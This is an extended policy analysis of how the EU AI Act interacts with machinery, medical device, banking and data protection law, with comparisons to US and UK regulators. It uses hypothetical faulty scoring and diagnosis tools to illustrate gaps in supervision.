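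The Commission must adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act.

That list leaves out Article 25, on written agreements with model suppliers, so the Commission doesn't have to copy it. The developer still has to document its model for the companies that build on it, but the robot maker loses a legal basis for demanding more. The list also leaves out the duties of deployers. A factory owner already has duties to workers under workplace safety law, so this loss is probably smaller than it would be for hospitals.

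It is also unclear how well machinery law can provide the AI Act's protection of fundamental rights, because the delegated acts add "health and safety requirements". Suppose the robot understands workers with a foreign accent less well. If it moves when it should not as a result, machinery law can treat this as a safety problem. But if the workers only have to repeat their instructions and lose a productivity bonus for being slower, an inspector might not regard the fault as a machinery matter, since nobody is in danger.

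| | Diagnosis software | Robot arm with high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI requirements are | AI Act, alongside the MDR | Machinery Regulation, after the Commission amends it |
| Outside assessor | Device body that must seek AI Act designation | Machinery body that needs no AI Act designation |
| Written agreement with the model's developer | Required | Not on the list to copy |
| Duties of the organisation using it | AI Act duties for the hospital | Mainly workplace safety law |
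| Start of the AI requirements | 2 August 2028 | By 2 August 2028, if the Commission acts in time |

The last row shows the main risk of moving the rules. If the Commission adopts the delegated acts late, the regulation has no fallback that would apply the AI Act's requirements to machinery in the meantime. Parliament or the Council can also object to the acts within two months, or four if either of them extends the period. To allow for the full four months, the Commission would have to adopt the acts by about the end of March 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act, but these only help a firm show that it meets a requirement and cannot replace requirements that have not been adopted.

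### How machinery left and devices stayed

The Commission did not propose to separate the two groups. Its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025 kept the AI Act as a horizontal law and proposed delaying the high-risk rules for products. On 16 December, however, its proposal to revise device law included an amendment to Annex I that would move medical devices to Section B, taking an important sector out of the general approach.

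On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted to go much further by deleting Section A and moving every law in it to Section B, including those on medical devices, as IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026) reports. AI products would then have been approved mainly under their sector laws. The Council wanted to keep both sets of requirements.

Negotiators failed to agree on 28 April and reached a deal on 6 May, according to MedTech Europe (2026), the medical technology industry's association. The deal moved only machinery out of Section A. The other industries in that section got a later start date, the narrower definition of a safety component and the equivalence clause. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany, which has a large machinery industry.

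The final preamble gives weaker reasons, saying that applying both laws to machinery "might lead to overlaps" and citing the specific nature of the sector. Both points apply equally to medical devices. A better reason for treating the groups differently, which the preamble omits, is that the main risk from machinery is physical injury, which machinery law already covers, whereas medical AI also affects who gets a diagnosis and treatment. MedTech Europe's account suggests that bargaining played a larger part than this difference in risk.

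### The argument over medical devices

MedTech Europe argues that device law already sets strict requirements for safety and performance, and that adding the AI Act creates work and delays products without raising standards. It wants the AI requirements to apply through device law, with the existing notified bodies checking them. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* adds that there was a real risk that simplification would remove the duties specific to AI, so the association doesn't ask for their abolition.

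Some clinicians share part of the complaint. The European Association for Nuclear Medicine's *Proposal for a Revision of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) supports strong device rules but describes certification as too complex, slow and expensive, particularly for software and devices that hospitals make themselves. It asks for more capacity at notified bodies. These complaints concern the MDR itself, and moving the AI rules into it would not speed up certification.

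Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), written by three academics two days before Parliament's vote, argues for keeping devices in Section A, partly because patients need safeguards now and a move would make them depend on future delegated acts. The postponement to August 2028 has weakened this argument, because patients will have to wait for most of the AI Act's safeguards either way. However, if devices stay in Section A, the duties will start automatically on a known date, whereas after a move they would start only if the Commission finished the delegated acts.

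The academics also argue that device law mainly covers safety and performance, so it can miss biased data, a lack of transparency and worse results for some groups of patients. The incorrect drug-abuse flags for patients who needed interpreters are an example.

The strongest argument against Parliament's approach may be that it would have removed the duties the AI Act gives hospitals as deployers, unless lawmakers wrote them into another law. Device law concentrates on manufacturers, but many mistakes happen when doctors use a product, for instance if they trust a suggestion that they should question.

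Both sides say their solution avoids duplication. The industry objects that two laws apply, and its opponents reply that the AI Act already lets the supplier use one procedure. The opponents are largely right about the text, since Article 43(3) already lets manufacturers use their existing notified bodies, as the industry asks. The industry can reasonably answer that nobody has yet gone through the combined procedure for a high-risk device, so its savings are unproven. If the procedure works, the remaining dispute is over whether hospitals should have AI duties and whether device approval should cover discrimination.

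### The reform that could reopen the question

The separate proposal to revise device law could still give the industry what it lost in May. Parliament's public health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026. *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. The full Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, so devices remained in Section A as of early December.

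On the day of the vote, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, which is a reason to treat the warning with caution, but the two changes would reinforce each other.

Commentators have said that the proposal relaxes the classification of some devices and ends fixed five-year recertification (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, September 2026). If the diagnosis software dropped to class I, it would no longer need an outside check and would therefore stop being high-risk under Annex I, without any amendment to the AI Act. If the new AI requirements in device law applied only to high-risk AI, as they will for machinery, they would not cover the software even if devices also moved to Section B.

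Changing the device classes therefore also changes how far the AI Act reaches. An official could list the software products that would move to a lower class and ask whether each one's AI risks are as low as its medical risks. Ending regular recertification raises a similar question, because it removes one chance for an outsider to notice that an AI product has become less accurate.

### A single regulator: the US Food and Drug Administration

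In the United States, a manufacturer of diagnostic software deals mainly with the FDA. The agency decides which class a device belongs to, reviews it before sale and collects reports of harm afterwards. The manufacturer does not have to prepare a separate file for the AI, and nobody has to coordinate a notified body with an AI authority.

This has made it easier to deal with software that changes. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan", and the agency published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the tests each change must pass, and the benefits and risks of making them. If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application.

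For example, the hospital supplier could plan to retrain its software on more notes that contain negations. The plan might allow the update only if the software drops fewer negations than before and does no worse on notes written through an interpreter. The supplier cannot use the plan to add a new medical purpose. The approach suits changes that the manufacturer controls, and the manufacturer may not control a new version of the developer's model.

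Similarly, under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not require a new assessment if the provider planned and documented them at the first one. But device law has its own test for significant changes, so a change could need no new assessment under the AI Act and still need approval under the MDR. The FDA applies only one test, which is an advantage of having a single regulator.

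The weakness of the American approach is that it depends entirely on whether the FDA has jurisdiction. In 2016 Congress excluded from its jurisdiction some software that supports doctors' decisions, provided the doctor can independently review the reasons for a recommendation. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, but a program that reads patient notes and explains its suggestions might qualify. The FDA would then not review it, and no general federal AI law would apply instead.

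Hospital-built AI raises the same problem under the single US regulator, the FDA, as it does in Europe. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create a specific framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use, as RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports. He thinks these systems should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

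The FDA mainly assesses whether a device is safe and effective. The health department's civil rights office largely handles discrimination in health care, and in 2024 it made hospitals that receive federal money responsible for avoiding discrimination in their use of decision tools. The American approach avoids a duplicate AI assessment, but different regulators still oversee medical safety and equal treatment.

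### What shared standards can merge

In practice, the engineers who write technical standards may do more to combine approvals than lawyers. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a firm that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A notified body can then check the product against a detailed document instead of arguing about what words like "appropriate" mean.

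The Omnibus requires the Commission to ask for standards or similar documents that help firms comply with the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I at the same time. A joint standard for medical AI could set out one risk management process, one way of describing test data and one audit of the quality system. It could specify how many patient notes the hospital supplier should test and for which groups it must report errors. Two notified bodies would then be less likely to demand different evidence for the same product.

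A standard cannot change who enforces a law or remove a duty that a legislature has imposed, and the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. Standards are also a poor place to decide political questions, such as how much worse software may perform for patients who need interpreters. Committees with many engineers from industry can specify how to measure the difference, but they have no particular authority to decide how much of it is acceptable.

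The request is for "standardisation deliverables", which include harmonised standards only where appropriate, so manufacturers could end up with a technical report that gives no presumption of conformity. The joint documents also have to build on harmonised standards that already exist under each law. Those for the AI Act are late, and several more have to appear before anyone can merge them with the device standards.

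Delays would also increase the work of notified bodies. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the amended Article 43(3) allows this only if the manufacturer also follows standards, or the Commission's common specifications, that cover all the AI requirements. Until those exist, the manufacturer has to use a notified body. The same article says that high-risk AI does not affect the manufacturer's choice of procedure, so some firms will probably argue that they can still assess their own products. Manufacturers of diagnosis software in class IIa or above need a notified body in either case, but they would have to compete for assessors who understand AI with firms that could otherwise have assessed their own products.

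### Signs that combined approval is failing

A shortage of notified bodies first shows up in longer waiting times. Officials should measure the time from a manufacturer's application to its certificate, and track products built on general-purpose models separately, since fewer bodies may be able to assess them. Another sign would be manufacturers withdrawing products or leaving out useful AI features because they cannot find an assessor. If the legislature responds by postponing the deadline again, as it did with the MDR, the combined procedure has not worked as intended.

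Delays in standards are harder to see from outside, because notified bodies will continue their assessments without them. Each body will decide for itself what evidence is sufficient, and manufacturers will learn which bodies ask for less. The Commission has already found divergent practices among notified bodies under the MDR. An authority could test for such differences by giving the same anonymised AI file to several bodies and comparing their assessments.

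A product can fit two categories with conflicting rules. Software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first can be a medical device, and the AI Act also lists emergency triage as a high-risk use in Annex III. Under the Omnibus, the provider follows the procedure in device law. The Omnibus does not make clear when the duties begin, however, because the Annex III rules start earlier than the Annex I rules. A careful manufacturer would prepare for the earlier date. If its competitors choose the later one, patients in neighbouring hospitals could have different levels of protection for eight months, even though the hospitals use the same kind of software.

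## Choosing the supervisor: the case of finance

Under the AI Act, a bank that builds a tool to score loan applicants carries out the conformity assessment itself, without a notified body. Applicants therefore depend mostly on whoever supervises the bank once the tool is in use, and a legislature has to decide who that should be.

### A new authority, the existing supervisor or both

A new AI authority can hire people who know how to test models. It could more easily notice that the diagnosis software, the scoring tool and the robot arm all drop negations, and it could interpret each duty the same way in every industry. But it would know little about lending, and it would have to start inspecting an industry that already uses AI widely. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national banking supervisors, reports in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector*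 (2025) that 92% of EU banks are deploying AI and the other 8% are testing it or discussing possible uses. These figures cover AI of all kinds, so they don't show how many banks use it to score applicants. If the new authority mostly sends questionnaires and rarely inspects a bank, it probably lacks the staff or the knowledge for the job.

The existing supervisor has inspectors, access to the bank's files and the power to threaten its licence. It can ask about the scoring tool during an inspection it would carry out anyway. But AI could become a minor item, behind capital, liquidity and fraud. Inspection plans that covered the bank's models year after year, but never the people those models turned down, would be a sign of this.

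Under a shared arrangement, the AI authority could supply technical experts while the financial supervisor leads the inspection and makes the decision. This combines the knowledge of both bodies but causes some delay. If the law gives both bodies full powers and neither the final say, a bank may have to answer the same questions twice, and each body may leave difficult cases to the other.

### How the EU divides the work

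A credit score estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a loan. The AI Act classes AI that scores individuals as high-risk, but not AI that scores companies or detects fraud.

Under paragraph 6 of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 74*, the national authority that supervises a financial institution also enforces the Act for its high-risk AI, as market surveillance authority, but only where the AI is directly connected with the financial services the institution provides. The scoring tool clearly meets this condition. If the same bank uses AI to sort job applicants, that system is also high-risk, but a different authority would probably supervise it because it has little to do with providing financial services.

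Financial supervisors are the default, but a member state can designate another authority, according to a passage of the preamble reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The passage also lets financial supervisors build their AI checks into existing inspections. Ireland has followed the default and named its central bank, which is responsible for both consumer protection and the soundness of banks. The July 2026 amendments kept this division, since the AI Office has sole charge of some systems but not of those that financial supervisors cover.

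The default gives supervision under the AI Act to a national authority, but the European Central Bank, which is not one, directly supervises the euro area's biggest banks. These banks, which hold most of the area's banking assets, therefore answer to the European Central Bank for their soundness and to a national body for the AI Act, although the default was supposed to give each bank one familiar supervisor.

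### Where banking rules satisfy the AI Act

The Act is also designed to spare banks from building a second set of procedures, through deemed compliance and permission to combine records.

| Duty in the AI Act | What a bank can do instead |
|---|---|
| Run a quality management system (Article 17) | Follow banking rules on internal governance, except for the parts on risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting |
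| Keep technical documents and logs (Articles 18, 19 and 26) | Keep them with the records that financial law already requires |
| Monitor the tool while using it (Article 26) | Follow banking rules on internal governance |
| Monitor the tool as its provider (Article 72) | Add the AI elements to an existing monitoring system, if protection is equivalent |
| Manage risks to health, safety and rights (Article 9) | Combine the work with existing risk procedures, but still do all of it |
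| Check data, allow human oversight and test accuracy (Articles 10, 14 and 15) | No general exception |
| Assess effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Reuse parts of the data protection assessment |

Only the rules in the first and third rows replace a duty. Those on records and monitoring by the provider let the bank run one system instead of two, but it still has to collect the same information. The bank can rely on its governance rules for matters such as who is accountable and how staff document their work, but because of the exceptions in the first row, the law does not assume that those rules deal with AI's risks to applicants.

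Even the third row is narrower than it looks. Under the Act, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority, and stop using the system. The exception for banks refers to the duty to monitor, so the duties to report and to suspend seem to remain. A bank that bought its scoring tool and found it misreading "no missed payments" could not simply note the problem in its internal risk report and keep using the tool.

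### What the European Banking Authority found

In November 2025 the EBA published a comparison of the AI Act with EU banking and payments law, concentrating on credit scoring, the main high-risk use in its field. *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions. The EBA regarded the Act as complementing banking law, which already gives supervisors a comprehensive way to manage risk, but expected that banks would need to make some effort to integrate the two.

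In the comparison, sector rules replace some duties, but a bank has to add most of them to what it already does. According to Bird & Bird, rules on outsourcing, risk management and digital resilience give banks a solid foundation, but banks will have to adapt their procedures to the AI requirements. A bank that buys its tool has less to do than one that builds it, since it normally has only the deployer's duties.

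The EBA saw no immediate need to write new guidelines or revise old ones. For 2026 and 2027 it planned to promote a common approach among financial supervisors and market surveillance authorities. It also planned to give the AI Office input and take part in the financial services subgroup of the European AI Board, where member states coordinate. Bird & Bird note that the European Parliament took a similar line in a resolution that month, which asked for clearer guidance and better cooperation between supervisors rather than new rules.

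This is good evidence that a bank can obey both laws, but it does not show that obeying banking law is nearly enough. Even if N26's impression that the two overlap by about 90% is correct, the remaining 10% might contain most of what protects applicants. *AI regulation in financial services*, by another law firm, Hogan Lovells, makes the related point that the absence of contradictions between the two frameworks does not mean they integrate seamlessly.

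Insurance supervisors have used existing insurance law to go beyond the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act classes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance as high-risk, but not AI that does so for other types of insurance, such as car insurance. In an August 2025 opinion, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority explained how insurance law applies to AI that the Act does not class as high-risk. It expects insurers to consider fairness, keep records and provide human oversight in proportion to the risk. A sector supervisor can therefore fill some gaps in a horizontal law if it chooses to.

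### The European Central Bank's objections

In an opinion adopted on 13 March and published in April, while legislators were still negotiating the Omnibus, the European Central Bank (2026) welcomed the rule that lets banking procedures count towards some AI duties, because it spares banks double reporting and conflicting views from supervisors. But the ECB pointed out that it has no mandate to enforce the AI Act, and that banking supervisors generally have different priorities from market surveillance authorities. As a result, prudential supervisors, whose job is to keep banks sound, usually "will not or cannot review requirements and pursue breaches under the AI Act".

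This is a problem for the AI Act's clauses that treat compliance with banking governance rules as sufficient. The banking supervisor who checks compliance may not be looking for harm to applicants. If the AI authority assumes that the supervisor is checking for it, the harm may go unnoticed by both.

Sharing information would help, but the law mainly provides for it in one direction. National authorities that supervise banks under the AI Act must give the European Central Bank any information that may be relevant to its prudential supervision. The European Central Bank said it needed an explicit legal basis to share information with the national AI authority, for example if its inspectors, while reviewing a bank's computer systems, found that a language model misreads applicants' documents. Without that basis, it said, it was unclear how the two could coordinate in practice. It wanted a similar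 arrangement between national banking supervisors and market surveillance authorities.

The European Union's Omnibus left Article 74 of the AI Act unchanged, but it requires market surveillance authorities and bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, to cooperate and exchange information with each other. So an equality body that suspects unfair lending now has a clearer route to the AI authority than the European Central Bank does.

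### One credit model, two assessments

The most difficult overlap arises because a bank may use closely related models to calculate how much capital it must hold and to approve loans. A large bank can get permission to base the capital calculation on an internal model that estimates how many borrowers will default. The Act's preamble excludes such models from the high-risk category. But EU capital rules also require an internal model to play an essential role in approving loans, because a bank will take more care over a model that it relies on itself. That brings the model close to credit scoring, which is high-risk.

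Suppose the bank's internal model uses the number of years an applicant has lived at the same address. The prudential supervisor has approved this factor because it predicts defaults fairly well. The market surveillance authority then finds that the factor disadvantages recent immigrants, and tells the bank to stop using it to score applicants. If the bank removes the factor only from its scoring tool, it will approve loans with one model and calculate capital with another, and the prudential supervisor may ask whether the approved model still plays an essential role. If the bank removes the factor from both, it may need new permission for its capital model.

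The European Central Bank warned that the two supervisors could give "different and potentially conflicting guidance", particularly since they would probably assess the models at different times. It accepted that exchanging information would not fully solve the problem.

This and the EBA's finding can both be right. The EBA compared the two sets of rules, and a rule on capital does not contradict a rule on fairness. The conflict appears when two authorities apply those rules to the same model. Comparing the texts alone will not reveal it, so the inventory of overlaps should also record which authority approves each model and which can order changes to it.

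There is no perfect answer for the bank in this example, but a sensible procedure would require each authority to consult the other before ordering a change to a shared model, and give the bank time to alter both versions together. The law should also say that the prudential supervisor cannot require a bank to use a discriminatory factor merely because it predicts defaults well.

### Should simple credit models be exempt?

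The European Central Bank (ECB) also asked legislators to exclude some simple models from the high-risk rules. The best known, logistic regression, gives each fact about an applicant a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of default. Banks have used it for decades, and anyone with the weights can see why an applicant scored badly. The ECB argued that the Act's heavier duties are meant mainly for models that people cannot easily explain, so applying them here would create work without reducing much risk. Its own guide to internal models treats linear regression more leniently than complex methods.

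This argument is reasonable about opacity but not about discrimination, because a fully transparent formula can still give a large negative weight to an applicant's postcode. Transparency makes the problem easier to find if somebody looks, and the high-risk duties exist partly to make sure somebody does. An exemption would also encourage banks to choose simpler models, which would be good if those models were fairer but less good if banks chose them to avoid checks.

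The proposed exemption would not have covered the bank with the faulty model. Suppose its language model reads letters from applicants' previous banks and records the number of missed payments, and a logistic regression uses that number to calculate the score. The regression is easy to explain, but the mistake happens earlier, when the language model reads the letters. The European Central Bank would have kept the duties for regressions that form part of a more complex system.

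Legislators left the credit-scoring entry in Annex III unchanged. They also did not settle how the Act's definition of AI applies to simple statistical tools, and Hogan Lovells says institutions have to make cautious assumptions about what the definition covers.

### Whom the supervisor protects

Even a diligent prudential supervisor could miss the bank's fault. Suppose the bank receives 2,000 loan applications in a month. For 1,900 of them, a credit agency supplies the applicant's payment history as figures. The other 100 applicants have recently arrived from abroad, and each provides a letter from their previous bank that says "no missed payments". The language model drops the "no" from 12 of the letters, and the tool refuses those 12 people.

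If the bank would have made €500 on each loan, it loses €6,000, too little to worry a prudential supervisor. The usual tests are also unlikely to reveal the fault. A bank checks a scoring model by comparing its predictions with what borrowers later did, but the 12 applicants never got loans, so they have no repayments to compare. The loans the bank did make will perform as expected, so the model works from the point of view of soundness.

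Finding the fault requires reading the refused applications, or at least comparing refusals between groups. Conduct supervisors, who deal with how firms treat their customers, have more reason to do this than prudential supervisors. Countries with separate bodies for the two jobs, such as the Netherlands, should probably give the conduct supervisor the leading role on credit scoring. Where one institution does both, it could give the work to its consumer protection staff and require every inspection to include a sample of refused applications. If a supervisor has inspected dozens of scoring tools and never found a wrongly refused applicant, its inspections are probably missing them.

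### The same tool under different authorities

Suppose a software company builds the scoring tool instead, and sells it to the bank, an online lender and a mobile phone company that wants to know whether customers will pay for their handsets. Under Article 74(6), the choice of supervisor depends on whether the firm is a financial institution, so several authorities could supervise the same tool.

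| Firm | Role | Likely authority under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | Provider | General market surveillance authority |
| Bank | Deployer | National financial supervisor |
| Online lender | Deployer | Authority for consumer credit, which may be a different body |
| Mobile phone company | Deployer | General market surveillance authority |

The online lender is the least certain case. The Act does not define "financial institution". Its preamble refers to the authorities that enforce EU consumer credit law, so a lender without a banking licence may still count as one. The banking supervisor enforces that law in some countries, and a consumer authority does in others.

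An applicant wrongly refused by all three firms would therefore have to know which authority to complain to in each case. The bank's supervisor could tell the bank to stop using the tool, while the online lender continued to use it because its authority had not heard about the fault. Only the authority supervising the software company could make the company correct the tool for everybody. A register showing which authority supervises each provider and deployer of a tool would help, as would a rule requiring any authority that finds a fault to inform the provider's authority.

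### Britain and the United States

Britain has no AI statute, so its financial supervisors apply their ordinary rules to whatever technology a firm uses. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of banks, has principles on model risk that took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks permitted to use internal models to calculate capital, and they cover AI models. The risks they cover include harm from breaking the law as well as financial loss.

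The Financial Conduct Authority supervises how banks and other consumer lenders treat people, so most lenders using the same scoring tool would answer to one conduct supervisor. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this "wait and see" approach and asked the authority to explain by the end of the year how its consumer protection rules apply to AI. General duties avoid most disputes about what counts as AI, but a lender may not know what those duties require of a scoring tool until the supervisor explains.

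On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the guidance on model risk that American banking agencies had relied on since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that experts who are independent enough to be objective challenge each model, that banks compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, and that more important models get closer attention.

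It is a weak substitute for an AI law. It does not set enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to illegal or unsafe practices. It also defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 version referred to adverse consequences in general. Refusing the 12 applicants would have almost no financial effect on the bank.

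Third, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. It would cover the bank's logistic regression but not the language model that reads the letters, which is the part of the tool that fails. The bank would have to rely on its general risk management for that part. The guidance does warn that poor inputs make a model riskier, so a careful examiner could still ask where the number of missed payments came from.

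The advice on bought models is more useful here. It recommends that a bank understand how a supplier's model works, what data the supplier used to develop it and how well it performs, even if the supplier will not hand over the code. But this is only advice to the bank, and it does not require the supplier to answer the bank's questions.

At the same time, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, used *Model Risk Management* (2026) to withdraw its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on both soundness and legal compliance. Federal law still bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain refusals, but OCC examiners no longer have this guidance telling them to consider compliance when they look at a scoring model.

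The agencies know the guidance is incomplete. They said in April that they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. According to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on 1 May that other risk management practices should support the adoption of generative AI in the meantime. She also called for an assessment of whether the Fed's guidance on AI was "fit for the future".

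Britain and the United States thus avoid the EU's problem of fitting a new law around banking rules, and neither has to decide whether a logistic regression is AI. But a sector supervisor can easily narrow its own expectations. In the United States, the three agencies could replace the guidance without a vote in Congress, whereas the European Central Bank had to ask legislators for an exemption for simple models and did not get it.

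### When supervisors read one duty differently

The EU's arrangement creates a different risk, because at least 27 national authorities will interpret the same credit-scoring duties and may disagree. Human oversight is a likely example. One supervisor might accept a loan officer who sees only the score and can override it, while another might require the officer to see the letter from the applicant's previous bank as well. Only the second officer could notice that the tool had recorded the opposite of what the bank wrote.

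Supervisors may also disagree about when an older scoring tool has changed enough to lose its exemption from the high-risk rules. Banks regularly recalculate the weights in their models using recent data. If one supervisor treats this as routine maintenance and another as a significant change, two banks with the same tool could have different duties for years.

The EBA's work on a common approach could prevent much of this, but it does not cover the general authority that supervises the phone company. National authorities could publish short descriptions of real cases, with the bank's name removed, to show what they accepted as human oversight or as a minor change. Software companies that sell one scoring tool in several countries would notice first where those decisions differ, because they would have to write different instructions for the same product.

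## Fitting AI rules to data protection law

Banking law and device law each cover one field, so legislators can debate whether AI duties belong in them. But data protection law is horizontal, like the AI Act, so neither is the sector rule or covers the whole of the other's subject.

A legislature could move the AI rules for machines into machinery law, because machinery inspectors already look for the injuries that a faulty robot causes. Moving AI rules into data protection law would not work as well, because data protection authorities look for misuse of personal data, and a model can hurt somebody without misusing any. EU legislators also could not simply give data protection oversight to the AI Office, because the Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to do that work and the AI Office is part of the European Commission.

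### What the AI Act leaves intact

Article 2(7) of the AI Act governs how the Act relates to the GDPR. Under the wording the European Union adopted in July 2026, data protection law applies to all personal data used in connection with the Act, and the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, with two exceptions. Article 4a lets firms use sensitive data to look for bias. Article 59 lets developers in an official sandbox reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose if they are building AI for certain public interests, such as health.

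Complying with the AI Act therefore does not make the use of personal data lawful. Even if the bank's scoring tool passes every check in the Act, the bank still needs a legal basis under the GDPR for reading applicants' letters. As under other "without prejudice" clauses, the bank has to obey both laws.

Despite Article 2(7), sandboxes offer a little relief from the GDPR. If a data protection authority helps to supervise a project and the firm follows its guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine the firm under the GDPR. The firm must still comply with the GDPR and remains liable for any damage it causes.

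### Using sensitive data to look for bias

The GDPR bans the use of especially sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion, unless an exception applies. One exception covers uses that serve a substantial public interest recognised in EU or national law, and Article 4a is such a law.

Article 4a replaces a provision that covered only providers of high-risk systems. Those providers can still use sensitive data where it is strictly necessary for their duty to look for bias. Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of any other AI system or model, can now do the same if the bias is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination, but Article 4a does not require them to look for it. The permission applies before the high-risk duties start, so that providers can prepare.

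A firm that uses the permission must meet six conditions as well as the GDPR's own rules:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The firm limits reuse of the data by technical means and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the firm documents their access.
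- The firm does not pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
- The firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes first.
- The firm's data protection records explain why it needed sensitive data.

Suppose the bank suspects that its tool treats an ethnic minority unfairly. It could write 1,000 fictional letters that differ only in the country of the applicant's previous bank, and count how often the model drops the "no" from "no missed payments". This test needs no sensitive data, so Article 4a would not allow the bank to use any. But fictional letters cannot show whether postcodes act as a proxy for ethnic origin, because that depends on where real people live. To test this, the bank may need to know the ethnic origin of real applicants, which it has probably never asked for. Article 4a does not require applicants to provide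 it.

Another difficulty is that the ban on sharing the data, read literally, stops the bank from showing it to an outside auditor or to the model's developer, who may be the only one able to correct the fault. Once the bank has deleted the data, its supervisor cannot repeat the test. The bank should therefore keep a description of its method and the error rates for each group, both of which it can share.

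The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which consists of the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* on 20 January 2026. They supported in principle a wider permission to test for bias with sensitive data, because undetected bias can do more harm than the test. But the Commission's original draft had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary", and they wanted the stricter wording back. They also wanted to limit the permission for ordinary AI systems to cases where bias could have sufficiently serious effects, and asked for examples.

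Legislators accepted much of this. Parliament and the Council both restored the strict standard, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The final text also specifies which harms justify using the data, though its preamble gives only one example outside the high-risk category: tools that score applications for public permits or licences.

The EDPB and EDPS also stressed that data protection authorities would be the main supervisors of data use under Article 4a. Article 4a does not mention this, but Article 2(7) supports it. The bank's financial supervisor could therefore ask why it had not tested for ethnic bias, while its data protection authority could ask why it had not used synthetic data. The bank can now lawfully satisfy both, so the two laws no longer conflict on paper, but the authorities may disagree about what is strictly necessary.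 If very few firms use the permission and hardly any report bias, they are probably avoiding testing for it.

### Two impact assessments for one welfare office

The GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. Authorities already apply this duty to AI. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is investigating whether X complied with it, among other duties, after reports that users could make X's chatbot, Grok, generate sexualised images of real people.

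From December 2027, the AI Act will require some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights as well. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, banks that score borrowers, and life and health insurers that use AI to assess risks or set prices. It applies only to uses listed in Annex III. A public hospital would need the assessment for AI that decides which emergency patients to treat first, but not for the diagnosis software, which is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

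Suppose a city's welfare office uses a system built on the faulty model to read applicants' documents and recommend which families should get emergency housing. This is an Annex III use, so the office must do both assessments, whose questions only partly overlap.

| Question for the welfare office | Data protection assessment | Fundamental rights assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What does the office use the system for? | Yes | Yes |
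| Does it need applicants' medical letters? | Yes | Not specifically |
| How will it keep the data secure? | Yes | Not specifically |
| How long and how often will it use the system? | Partly | Yes |
| Who could be harmed? | People whose data it uses | Everyone likely to be affected |
| What could go wrong for them? | Risks from the use of their data | Any risk to their rights |
| How will staff oversee the system? | Only as a safeguard for data | Yes |
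| What happens if the harm occurs, and how can people complain? | Partly | Yes |

Suppose a letter from a landlord says that a mother "has no other home", and the model drops the "no". A good data protection assessment should cover this risk, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. But it might describe the problem as a wrong entry that the mother can ask the office to correct. The fundamental rights assessment also has to cover where the family, including any children not named in the documents, will sleep in the meantime. It must explain how a caseworker could notice the mistake and overrule the recommendation.

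Under the amended Article 27(4) of the AI Act, if parts of a deployer's data protection assessment already meet one of the Act's requirements, the deployer can refer to them in its fundamental rights impact assessment or copy them into it. The AI Office must provide a template that allows for this. The deployer has less to write, but must still answer the questions that its data protection assessment did not cover.

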